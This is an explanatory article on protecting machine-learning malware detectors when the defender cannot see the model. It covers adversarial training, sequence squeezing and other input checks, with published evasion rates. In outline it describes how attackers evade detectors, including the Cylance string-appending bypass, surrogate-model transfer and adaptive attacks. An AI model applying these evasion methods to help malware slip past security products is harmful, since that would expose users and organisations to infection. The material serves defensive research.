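# Defending malware detectors without access to the trained model

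## What does it mean to defend a detector without its model?

A malware detector is a program that labels files as malicious or benign. Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware or spyware. Older detectors relied mostly on signatures, which are stored patterns from known malicious files, but signatures do badly on files that nobody has seen before. Vendors have therefore added machine learning models, which are trained on large collections of labelled files to estimate how likely a new file is to be malicious.

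Those models make mistakes that a malware author can search for. The best-known remedies retrain the model or use its internals. Many people who depend on a detector can do neither, because they bought it as a finished product or reach it over a network. They can still use an external defence, which leaves the trained model untouched and changes only its input, its output or what runs beside it.

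### From file to verdict

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) splits a detector into three parts: a dataset of labelled files, a feature extractor that turns a file into numbers, and a classifier that turns the numbers into a verdict. The extractor can use static analysis, which reads the file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the file in isolation and records what it does, such as which system functions it calls. Most detectors use static analysis, which is faster and safer. Some systems use both, which takes more resources.

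Designers of static detectors also choose how much of the feature selection to do by hand. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, has described a network that it built to resemble one in its own products. The network takes features that engineers picked: fields from the file's header, statistics about its sections, and the text strings inside it, all encoded as a fixed-length row of bits. Other detectors learn patterns directly from the raw bytes. FireEye (2019), a security firm, presented one that reads a sequence of 102,400 bytes and outputs the probability that the file is malware. The firm trained its baseline version on 15.6 million Windows programs. A third option is to turn the file into an image. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a detector that passes this image to a network first trained on photographs.

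Whatever the features, the classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold converts the score into a label. The detector labels a file x malicious when s(φ(x)) ≥ τ, where φ(x) is the file's features, s is the scoring function and τ is the threshold. Raising τ lets more malware through, while lowering it increases the false positive rate, the share of benign files flagged as malicious.

Vendors and researchers set this threshold very differently. Kaspersky set it so that its network would flag one benign file in 100,000, and at that setting the network caught about 60% of the malware in the test collection. Li and colleagues test at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which they regard as typical. On a million benign files, that is 10 false alarms for Kaspersky against 5,000 to 20,000 for Li and colleagues. The difference matters because an external defence adds its own false alarms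 to the detector's. A filter that wrongly stops one benign file in a hundred could look tolerable in the research setting, but it would add about 10,000 false alarms to Kaspersky's 10.

### What an attacker changes

In malware detection, an adversarial example is a malicious file altered so that it still works but the detector classifies it as benign. The idea comes from image recognition. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) give the usual formulation in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*: for an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, find the smallest change r such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r is still a valid input. This formulation suits photographs because any pixel can change colour slightly and the result is still a photograph.

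Both adding r to x and looking for the smallest r are hard to apply to a program, because it consists of discrete items such as instructions and function calls. A function call can't be changed slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does. An arbitrary change to a single byte may crash it. So the attacker has to choose from a limited set of alterations that preserve what the program does. The altered program is therefore better written as x′ = a(x), where a is one of those alterations, than as x + r.

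The word "smallest" also fits malware poorly. An altered image has to stay close to the original because a person might look at it, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and the attacker can add content in bulk as long as the running code ignores it. Executables range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, so a large file is not suspicious in itself. When Kaspersky simulated attacks on its network, it let the attacker add strings to a file but never remove any, because removing them from a working program is much harder. A defence designed around small changes, as most defences for images are, may therefore fail against attacks that add a lot of content.

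Having to produce a working file limits attackers, sometimes a great deal. Li and colleagues attacked one undefended image-based detector in two ways. The first attack used full knowledge of the model to adjust the detector's numerical input directly, without producing a program, and it succeeded every time. The second rewrote real Windows programs, guided only by the detector's score, and succeeded on about 13% of them. The need for a working file may not explain the whole gap, because the second attack also had less knowledge of the model. The success rate also varies by detector, and the same rewriting attack beat MalConv, a well-known raw-byte detector, more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think the image-based detector blurs out small local edits.

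### Two meanings of "black-box"

A black box is a model that somebody cannot see into, and in research on malware that somebody is nearly always the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, and a black-box attacker sees at most its answers. Usage varies even here. Rosenberg and colleagues keep "black-box" for attacks that rely on the label alone and call an attack that uses the score "gray-box", while Li and colleagues give their black-box attacker the score. Kaspersky sorts attackers by where the software runs:

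- If the model sits on the customer's machine, an attacker can take it out and study it, which makes the attack white-box.
- If the machine computes the features and a company server holds the model, the attacker knows the features but not the model, and the attack is grey-box.
- If the server does both jobs, the attack is black-box.

What the defender can use is a separate question, and most of the literature answers it by assumption. He and colleagues are open about theirs: the defender is usually the detector's developer and so has perfect knowledge of the dataset, the feature extractor and the classifier. That is a fair description of a vendor, and a poor one of the vendor's customers. (He and colleagues also report that none of the 26 representative defences in their survey had undergone evaluation in a real-world system, so it is uncertain how well these would serve even the vendor.)

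A defender can know less about a detector than an attacker does, as a case from July 2019 shows. Skylight Cyber, a security firm, announced in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that it had reverse-engineered the model inside CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product, which runs on the customer's own computers. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), appending certain strings to a malicious file was enough to evade detection. The reported success rate was about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that the bypass was universal and said that it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances.

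Whichever figure is right, the outsiders had learned things about the model that its paying users did not know. Those users also could not have made BlackBerry's repairs, which added tamper checks to the parser (the part that reads a file and extracts its features), strengthened the model against features that had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to let the patch install and to add detection elsewhere, for instance at a web proxy or mail server. It doubted that the patch would end the problem, since the remaining features probably left an attacker enough room to deceive the model. CERT inferred this from other fields such as facial recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder.

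The gap between attacker and customer has probably widened since. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that large language models cut the time needed to understand five commercial endpoint products from weeks to days, though this rests on an internal evaluation without published measurements. *LLMでEDRを“丸裸”に AIで防御ロジックを解析する時代が始まる* (@IT, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the security firm SpecterOps extracted the local decision-tree models of Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR and reproduced their scores outside the product. SpecterOps added that Cortex XDR also analyses data in the cloud, so knowing the local models is not enough to defeat the whole product. Elze remarks that most defenders will never take their own product apart and should not have to.

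An attacker without access to the model can still imitate it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. The clone, called a surrogate model, is useful because an adversarial example made against one model tends to fool another, which is known as transfer. Kaspersky tested this on its own network by training several surrogates with different architectures on new files, labeled by its scanner or by the original model, and then attacking the surrogates. The resulting examples fooled the original about as well as a direct attack had, but took more steps. However, the surrogates used the same feature extraction as the original, which an attacker could recover from the customer's copy of the software. A defender without the model can also build a surrogate.

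### The problem in symbols

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) formally stated the defender's problem in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* Let f be a trained model whose owner will not disclose its architecture or parameters. The defender can only submit inputs to f and receive its outputs. The question is whether the defender can use these queries alone to develop a defensive operation R that yields a protected model R(f).

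They consider two kinds of operation. One is adversarial training, which retrains f on adversarial examples; it needs the weights, so it drops out. The other puts a component D in front of f, so that

R(f)(x) = f(D(x)),

and only D has to be learned, which Zhang and colleagues do by estimating from f's answers how D should change.

The statement itself does not confine the defender to the input side. A more general form is

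R(f)(x) = g( f(t₁(x)), …, f(tₖ(x)), h ).

Here t₁ to tₖ are altered versions of the file, g is a rule that combines the detector's outputs, and h is anything else the defender consults, such as a second detector or a log of earlier queries. This reduces to the formula of Zhang and colleagues when there is a single version and no further rule, and becomes a vote when there are many versions and a majority rule.

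The defender has one small advantage if the malware detector is static, because the attacker's file has to run but the defender's altered copies do not. The detector only reads the copies, so they only have to remain readable to its parser, and the user still receives the original. The defender loses this advantage with a dynamic detector, because a copy that crashes shows no behaviour to judge.

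To describe a malware defender's position, the statement also needs a limit on false alarms and a fuller description of the attacker. If R(f) labelled every file malicious, the evasion rate (the share of adversarial examples that the detector calls benign) would be zero but the detector would be useless, so R(f) has to agree with f on nearly all ordinary benign files. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks whose changes stay within a fixed numerical distance of the original, and they test on images. This excludes an attacker who can append a megabyte of harmless text to a file. Many tests also leave out the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack against it. Such an attacker targets R(f), and a defence that only hides the weaknesses of f may have new ones of its own.

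### Five levels of access

Defenders without the model differ a good deal in what they can query it for, so "only queries" is still too coarse a description. The levels below are ordered from least to most access.

| Defender's access | What the defender can do | Who is typically in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and verdicts | Watch files arrive and see what the detector decides about each | A company using a bought product |
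| Labels on request | Submit any file, including altered copies, and receive "malicious" or "benign" | A scanning service that runs other firms' detectors |
| Scores on request | Submit any file and receive a number | A user of a third-party model whose interface returns its confidence |
| Training data | Train surrogate models on the files the detector learned from | A user of a closed model with a published dataset |
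| Weights | Compute gradients, retrain, change the features | The vendor |

A company that sees only traffic and verdicts cannot experiment on the detector, but it can add other defences around it. Endpoint products commonly pass on raw records of processes, files and network connections even when they raise no alert, and Elze recommends that customers build their own detections from those records. This level of access overlaps with the next, because a customer who can scan any file they choose can already get labels on request, at least in small numbers. An attacker who buys a licence can do the same.

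VirusTotal, a public service that checks an uploaded file with many vendors' antivirus engines and shows each result, is the obvious example of labels on request. A service like this can submit ten altered copies of a suspicious file and compare the results. But each copy takes computing time, and He and colleagues stress that heavy computation during detection harms the user's experience.

Scores carry much more information than labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and a cleaned copy of a benign file lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.93. The label is "malicious" both times, so only a defender who sees the scores learns that the cleaning helped and can adjust it further in the same direction. But an attacker with the same interface learns just as quickly.

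Where training data belongs on this scale is debatable. A defender who has it can build a surrogate with a good chance of resembling the original, but may be unable to query the detector at all, so one level of access does not always include the levels below it. Vendors seldom release their own collections, since labelling software takes expertise and well-labelled files are valuable. Public data can partly replace them. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) announces a dataset with labels and computed features for over 3.2 million files in six formats. This is enough to train a respectable detector without a vendor's private collection, though it may not closely imitate a particular product. Zhang and colleagues object to surrogates for this reason, arguing that choosing a suitable one already requires some knowledge of the type and function of the model it replaces.

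The formal statement also leaves out that the detector f changes over time. Cylance's corrected model reached customers automatically, and BlackBerry described its models as needing periodic retraining, with a sixth generation already in use. A protective component fitted to last month's detector may sit in front of a different one today, and the component's owner may not have been told.

Both vendors and defenders have reasons to accept a defence that works without access to the model. The vendor's first reason is secrecy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) observes that a model that has to detect hostile behaviour is normally assumed to be secret, and that an attacker who obtains it can use it to avoid detection. A vendor that opened its weights to every customer would also open them to any attacker posing as one, though this argument is much stronger for a model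 on a server than for one already on the customer's disk. The second reason is privacy. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a disclosed model, and security products collect some of their training files privately. Retraining might put off a defender even if the vendor handed over everything. Li and colleagues update their detector every month with 500 newly labelled files, and labelling malware takes either an expert's time or slow runs in isolation. An ordinary update took 0.24 hours on one graphics card. Their fastest robust version took three times as long, and the slowest took 18.4 hours, nearly 77 times as long. A scanning service with dozens of detectors from different vendors would have to do this kind of extra work for each of them at every update, whereas a component that works from the outside could serve several at once if it transfers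 well enough.

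## How well do defences with full access work?

A vendor can make the model itself more robust, usually through adversarial training, which retrains it on correctly labelled adversarial examples. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences for neural networks, and all but adversarial training did worse on malware than on images. Adversarial training is therefore a sensible standard for judging external defences, although it protects a detector much less completely than one might expect.

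### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, write the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, x for a file and y for its correct label. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that still work. The loss L grows as the detector's answer gets further from y, and E is the average over the training files. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who finds the working version of each file that the detector gets most wrong. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep the average loss on those versions low. Training has to alternate between the two, because every change to θ can change which versions are worst.

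The inner step needs the weights only if the defender searches by gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. A search guided by the detector's scores needs no weights, though it usually takes longer. The outer step always changes the model. Adjusting an existing network requires its weights, but training a new one from scratch requires only the training data and the right to replace the old model. A customer who bought a finished product doesn't have the right to replace its model. The customer could carry out the inner step with enough queries, but would have no model to train on the resulting adversarial examples.

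Even a vendor can only approximate the inner maximum. Verwer and colleagues describe each program by 22,761 yes-or-no features and let the attacker switch on any that are off, which gives far too many versions to try. The detector therefore trains only on the versions the search finds, and a better search may still find one that evades it. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some malicious files may have no version that evades the detector, so a defender with few malware samples may get few adversarial examples to train on. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time, at least for detectors that read raw bytes. According to *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, this is because both training and testing require many adversarial examples.

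### Two early tests

One experiment shows what can happen when a defender retrains on one batch of adversarial examples at a time. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, trained a neural network, the generator, to add features to malicious programs until a detector classified them as benign. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and it classified programs by which of 160 system functions they called. The attacker knew these features but saw only the forest's answers. It used those answers to train a surrogate model, and trained the generator against the surrogate. The share of malware that the forest caught fell from about 95% to below 1%.

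Hu and Tan then retrained the forest on the altered examples, and it caught all of them. When they retrained the generator against the new forest, detection fell to zero within one pass through the training data. They repeated this ten times and got the same result each time. The forest had apparently learned to recognise each generator's output without learning anything that helped against the next one.

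The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because it altered lists of features without having to produce a working program. But the order of moves is realistic, since an attacker can test a new release as soon as it comes out, while the vendor has to collect and label enough of the new malware before retraining.

In the robust malware detection challenge, which Verwer and colleagues describe, attackers could not adapt to the defences because neither side knew the other's methods. The nine teams submitted four sets of altered malware and five defended neural networks. An undefended network missed between 85% and 100% of the altered files, depending on the attack. The winning team's adversarially trained network missed at most 4.7%, which was less than the 8% of unaltered malware it missed.

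The blind format made the defences look stronger than they were, however. When the winning team tested its attack with full knowledge of a similar network, about 16% of the files evaded detection. Verwer and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's missing knowledge and to the longer training of the submitted network. Two of the other attacks evaded the undefended network at least 94% of the time but never evaded a defended one, so a test using only these two would have made all the defences look perfect.

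The choice of attack in training also mattered a great deal. A baseline network trained against a standard gradient attack let through 6% of the files altered by that attack and 44% of those altered by the winning team's attack. The attack used in training had found too low a value for the inner maximum in the formula.

### Adversarial training when malware keeps changing

Li and colleagues tested adversarial training under conditions closer to a vendor's, on the image-based detector that they update every month. Each update trains the detector on the newest files and a fixed collection of older ones, with the aim of finding features that look alike in both groups. They then continued training this detector on altered files. They built five variants, which all alter the new files but differ in the attack they use and in what they do with the old files.

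Three of the five variants use projected gradient descent (PGD), the white-box attack on the detector's numerical input. PGD repeatedly shifts every pixel of the file's image slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. One variant leaves the old files as they are, one shifts them to cause as many errors as possible, and one shifts them to move the detector's answers as far as possible from its answers on the originals. Li and colleagues trained each of the three at two strengths, with a limit of 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The other two variants use MalGuise, the black-box attack that rewrites real programs. One leaves the old files unaltered, and the other rewrites them too.

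The table gives results for the undefended detector and five of the eight defended versions, averaged over five months and three false positive rates. "Strong PGD" is the attack with the limit of 8.

| Training | Strong PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
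| Strong PGD, new files only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Strong PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on PGD attacks protected detectors up to about the attack strength used in training. Against the detector trained on weak PGD with both old and new files, the weak attack succeeded 3.2% of the time, but the strong attack succeeded three times out of four. Training at the higher strength prevented most of these failures but lowered ordinary detection by 10 to 16 percentage points.

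Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. The detectors trained on MalGuise failed against PGD as badly as the undefended detector, and those trained on PGD did about as well against MalGuise as the undefended one. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD altering every pixel a little, while MalGuise alters a few places in the file.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023), however, reports that training a raw-byte detector on some types of attack can make it more robust to others. A summary of the project, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), adds that in the best case training cut the success rate of one advanced attack from 90% to 5%, and that versions of an attack that took less effort to produce were usually good enough to train on. How well this protection carries over probably depends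 on the detector and on how similar the attacks are, so a vendor can't count on it for an attack it hasn't tried.

The defence in the last row of the table has the lowest success rate for MalGuise but is the least useful. That detector misses more than two thirds of ordinary malware, because its old training files now resemble neither ordinary malware nor the new month's. A success rate counts only files that the detector would otherwise have caught, so the detection rate matters too. If the rates in the table hold for all the malware each detector normally catches, the undefended detector would still catch about 61% of malicious files under a MalGuise attack (0.703 × 0.871). The version trained only on new files would catch 66%, and the version in the last row 30%. The best of these defences gains about five percentage points over doing nothing and takes three times the computing time. The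 true detection rates are probably lower for all three, since Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine of their models had caught.

### Building robustness into the detector

A vendor can also design the model so that certain alterations cannot help the attacker. Two of the networks in the challenge had only non-negative weights, so switching on a feature could never lower the malicious score. An attacker who can only add features therefore gains nothing. The better of the two networks let through at most 2% of the altered files and shared first place among the defences, but it made more mistakes on unaltered files. Its F1 score on those files, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.883, compared with 0.905 for the winning team's network and 0.913 for the undefended one.

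Real attackers can do more than add. They can replace a call to one function with a call to an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, propose a framework called ERDALT to deal with this. Their detector computes its score as

s(x) = m(Aφ(x)),

where φ(x) again stands for the file's features, A is a layer that only adds, subtracts and rescales them, and m is a monotonic classifier, meaning that its score never falls when one of its inputs rises. In the example, A could build a new feature that counts both functions together, which the replacement would leave unchanged.

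To train A, the defender needs examples of files before and after an attack. Each alteration changes the features by some vector δ, and a penalty during training pushes every entry of Aδ to be zero or more. If it succeeds for every alteration available to the attacker, then after n of them

Aφ(x′) − Aφ(x) = Aδ₁ + … + Aδₙ ≥ 0.

No input to m has decreased, so the score has not decreased either, and the detector still classifies as malicious any file it classified that way before. This guarantee holds for any number of alterations, so it suits malware better than guarantees that cover only changes up to a fixed size, such as those from randomised smoothing.

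The guarantee requires that there be finitely many vectors δ and that the defender know all of them during training, so it does not cover new kinds of alteration. For this reason, Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT "empirically robust" and reserve "certifiably" for a stricter design, which combines a monotonic classifier with 40 features that they chose by hand because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them. They also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic function. Requiring monotonicity therefore does not in principle rule out a good robust detector, though requiring A to be linear might.

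Gimenez and colleagues gave each defence 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from. They then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, and counted the files it still caught under all eight attacks. An ordinary neural network still caught 82% of the files, and ERDALT caught 96%. ERDALT also had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve (AUC), at 93.0% against 91.6%. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

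Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, were better detectors than neural networks in this test, with an AUC of 97.5% on the same features without any defence. With adversarial training, the standard defence, the tree-based models withstood about 95% of the attacks and lost no AUC, so ERDALT had no clear advantage. Combining the two defences stopped every attack but lowered the AUC to 85.5%. The stricter design also stopped every attack, with an AUC of 69.0% for a monotonic network and 76.2% for monotonic trees.

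It is hard to say what these losses would mean in a product, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no vendor would use. It does not measure how much malware a detector catches when it may flag only one benign file in 100,000. The robustness figures also come from ready-made attacks limited to 60 seconds each, and nobody designed an attack against ERDALT itself.

### What full access buys

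Unlike its customers, a vendor can keep training its detector as attackers change. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit for seven Android malware detectors. They ran 15 rounds of adversarial training with a white-box attack that learns by trial and error which alterations to make. Afterwards, this attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, and an attack not used in the training succeeded 16.3% of the time. The average F1 score in the first month of use fell from 80.4 to 74.8 (out of 100).

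They then repeated the training with the second attack, which always makes the choice that looks best at the moment and so produces less varied examples. That attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time against detectors trained on it, and the learning attack succeeded 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, which may also partly explain why Hu and Tan's forest never got ahead of the attack.

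In both experiments, the attacker had the same set of alterations as the defender. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors with only half of the alterations. As they gradually gave the attacker the rest, the learning attack's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with PGD and MalGuise, except that here the attack stayed the same and only gained more alterations.

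Routine updates can also undo the protection. Over a simulated three years, McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled files. Ordinary updates kept the detectors accurate, but the attack's average success rate rose to 19.4%, compared with 0.1% for hardened detectors that got no updates. When the updates included fresh adversarial examples, the rate stayed at 0.6% and the detectors were almost as accurate as with ordinary updates. The 0.6% figure is optimistic because the attacker in this test learned nothing new in three years. Only someone who controls the training can add adversarial examples to the updates.

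An external defence therefore doesn't have to stop every attack to compare well with retraining. If it limited an attack its designers had prepared for to a success rate of 5% to 15%, while lowering ordinary detection by a few percentage points, it would do about as well as most of the retrained detectors here. If it failed against alterations its designers had not thought of, it would share that weakness with retrained detectors.

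## Can a file be cleaned or checked before the detector judges it?

A defender who cannot change the detector can still change its input, most simply by cleaning each file first to remove whatever an attacker may have added. In the notation used earlier, the detector's output is then f(D(x)), where D is the cleaning step. The defender can also run the detector on the original file and compare the two scores. If f(x) and f(D(x)) are far apart, the original score depends on details that cleaning removes, which should be rare for ordinary files and common for adversarial examples.

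Cleaning and checking inputs both come from image recognition, where cleaning can mean reducing the number of colours or blurring the picture slightly. Such changes hardly affect an ordinary photograph but can spoil an attacker's carefully chosen alteration. A list of system calls has no colours to reduce, so malware researchers have had to find other ways to simplify an input.

### Sequence squeezing

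*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simplification for dynamic detectors. Its detector reads a trace, the list of system calls a program made while running, and distinguishes 314 types of call. Many of these types are near duplicates. For example, the Windows calls GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW do the same job for different text encodings. A detector can still learn to treat two such calls differently if the malware in its training data happened to use one more often, and an attacker can then use the other.

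Sequence squeezing removes these distinctions in four steps:

1. Represent each type of call by 32 numbers, so that calls that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers.
2. Merge the two closest types into a group, and repeat until 157 groups remain. If two groups have centres u and v and contain m and n types of call, the centre of the merged group is (mu + nv)/(m + n).
3. Replace every call in the trace with its group's representative, which is the member closest to the centre. The detector already knows this call, so it needs no retraining.
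4. Run the detector on both traces, and flag the program as adversarial if |f(x) − f(D(x))| > 0.18.

Halving the vocabulary was a compromise. Reducing it to a third of its original size merged unrelated calls, and the detector lost 7% of its accuracy. Reducing it to two thirds left the attacker enough freedom that the share of attacks caught fell by 5%.

The threshold of 0.18 is the largest difference between the two scores for any file in the training set, so the check flags none of those files. The threshold therefore depends on a single file, and adding more training files can only raise it. A less fragile method is to choose an acceptable false positive rate and use the scores of clean inputs to set the threshold that gives it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) does this for systems that recognise people by voice, and also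 flags inputs whose score changes a lot after cleaning.

The following example uses replacements from Rosenberg and colleagues' published list, but the trace and scores are invented. A malicious program makes three calls, and an attacker has added two harmless ones.

| Recorded call | Origin | After squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| GetComputerNameW | Malware | GetComputerName |
| DrawTextExA | Added | DrawTextEx |
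| CopyFileExW | Malware | CopyFile |
| FindResourceExW | Added | FindResource |
| EncryptMessage | Malware | CryptEncrypt |

Suppose the detector scored the unaltered malware at 0.95 and classifies anything below 0.5 as benign. The two additions lower the score to 0.30, so the program would get through. The attacker picked those exact variants because the detector treats them as signs of benign software. Squeezing replaces them with related variants that carry less weight, and the score rises to 0.65. The difference of 0.35 is above 0.18, so the defence flags the program. A benign program whose score moves from 0.08 to 0.12 passes.

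The check fails if the attacker adds calls that squeezing doesn't change, such as GetCursorPos. The score might then rise by only 0.11, from 0.30 to 0.41, so the defence would accept the program as benign.

Squeezing requires the detector's scores but not its weights. A defender who sees only the verdict would notice a difference only when squeezing changes it, and would miss a rise in score from 0.10 to 0.40. The defender also needs a collection of ordinary traces to form the groups and set the threshold. Rosenberg and colleagues used the training data, but another large collection might work, since neither step uses labels.

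A bigger obstacle is that the defender must be able to give the detector an edited trace. Rosenberg and colleagues could do so because they had built the detector. A customer submits a program, and a dynamic detector records the trace itself, so the customer can't squeeze the trace first. The customer would have to rewrite the program to use the representative calls, and the rewritten program would still have to run. Squeezing therefore suits a vendor that doesn't want to retrain, or a company that records its own traces and sends them to somebody else's model for scoring, but not most buyers of a finished product.

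### Judging a substitute, or not asking the detector at all

Rosenberg and colleagues compared squeezing with several other defences, two of which replace the input completely. The nearest-neighbour defence finds the training trace z* closest to the new trace x and returns f(z*) as the verdict on x. It relies on the attacker making few changes, so that altered malware still lies closer to other malware than to anything benign.

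In this scheme, the detector never runs on the new trace. A defender could collect labels for all the training traces in advance, querying the detector once per trace and needing no other output from it. But the result is a separate, rather simple classifier that copies the detector's labels and loses any ability the detector has to classify unfamiliar programs. The search is also slow when the training set is large.

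Defense Sequence-GAN gives the detector a generated trace in place of the program's own. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial examples and the other to tell them from real ones. Rosenberg and colleagues trained one GAN on benign traces and another on malicious ones. For each new program, they generated 200 traces with each GAN and gave the detector whichever of the 400 was closest to the program's own trace. The method requires benign and malicious traces and the ability to request labels, but not the model's weights.

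Adversarial signatures are a check that does not consult the detector. They exploit the fact that calls in a working program depend on one another. A program closes a network connection only after opening one, for instance, and calls that an attacker inserts often don't fit their surroundings. For every run w of five consecutive calls, the defender computes

p(w) = N_adv(w) / (N_adv(w) + N_ben(w)),

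where N_adv(w) and N_ben(w) are the numbers of adversarial examples and benign training files that contain w. A run with p(w) = 1 never occurs in the benign files, and a new program that contains even one such run counts as adversarial. Runs of four calls were too common and led to false alarms on 0.5% of the test files. Runs of six were too specific and missed 15% more of the attacks.

Of all these defences, signatures need the least from the detector once they are in place, because they use only the trace. To create them, however, the defender needs adversarial examples, obtained by attacking the detector through its outputs or by attacking a surrogate model.

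### The 2019 comparison

Rosenberg and colleagues started with 500,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and ran each for two minutes in an isolated environment that recorded its calls. They labelled a program malicious if at least 15 of the roughly 60 products on VirusTotal flagged it, and benign if none did. They left out programs flagged by 1 to 14 products, along with malware that tried to detect the isolated environment. About 400,000 programs remained, but the team lacked the hardware to use them all, so they trained on 54,000 and tested on 6,000. The test programs were six months newer than the training programs, and a fifth of the malware families appeared only in the test set.

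The detector was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence in order and keeps a summary of what it has read. It classified the trace in windows of 140 calls and labelled the program malicious if any window looked malicious. Without a defence, it classified 91.8% of the ordinary test files correctly. The same type of detector reached 98.3% on a larger test set, so the defences may have been tested on a weak version of it. Rosenberg and colleagues could not find a commercial detector of this kind to test.

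They used four attacks, all of which only added calls, up to 93 in each window:

- The random attack added arbitrary calls, and evaded the undefended detector 23% of the time.
- The transferred attack chose calls by the gradient of a surrogate model, and succeeded 99.99% of the time.
- The white-box attack used the gradient of the detector itself, and always succeeded.
- The adaptive attack also took account of the defence. Before any defence was in place it always succeeded too.

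The table shows adversarial recall, the share of adversarial examples that the defence flags or the detector classifies as malicious. The first row follows from the success rates above. In the last column, "setup" means the resources needed to prepare the defence, and "use" means those needed to run it on each file.

| Defence | Adaptive | White-box | Transferred | Random | False positives | Overhead (setup / use) |
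|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 77.03% | 0.89% | none / none |
| Sequence squeezing | 38.76% | 86.96% | 48.57% | 99.14% | 0.99% | low / low |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 13.18% | 50.49% | 57.38% | 97.35% | 3.85% | high / high |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.68% | 88.78% | 56.12% | 40.56% | 1.32% | none / high |
| Nine models, same part of the trace | 19.65% | 47.91% | 73.00% | 84.54% | 0.81% | high / high |
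| Nine models, different parts of the trace | 22.72% | 86.27% | 56.79% | 85.55% | 0.84% | high / high |
| Adversarial signatures | 11.65% | 75.36% | 75.38% | 99.78% | 0.89% | high / low |
| Adversarial training | 11.16% | 48.32% | 12.39% | 99.09% | 0.91% | high / none |

Squeezing caught 87% of the white-box examples but required running the detector twice. It also did better than any other defence against the adaptive attacker, who kept to calls that squeezing does not change and reworked the trace until the detector's two scores agreed. That attacker still got past it 61% of the time, and the true figure may be higher because the attack stopped after ten rounds. The drop in attack success from 99.9% to 15% reported in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to an attacker who has the detector's weights and does not know about the defence.

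Squeezing's advantage over the other cleaning methods may come from its use of both traces. The nearest-neighbour and GAN defences rely entirely on the substitute, so an adaptive attacker only has to make them choose a benign one. With squeezing, the attacker has to keep both scores low and close together. Speaker recognition experiments are consistent with this. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports an attack designed to get through one particular purifier. The attack raised the system's equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where wrongful acceptances and rejections are equally common) to 53.3% with the purifier in place, but the rate was 1.2% on the same recordings without it. An attack that succeeds on the cleaned input may fail badly on the original, and a defender who checks both can notice the difference.

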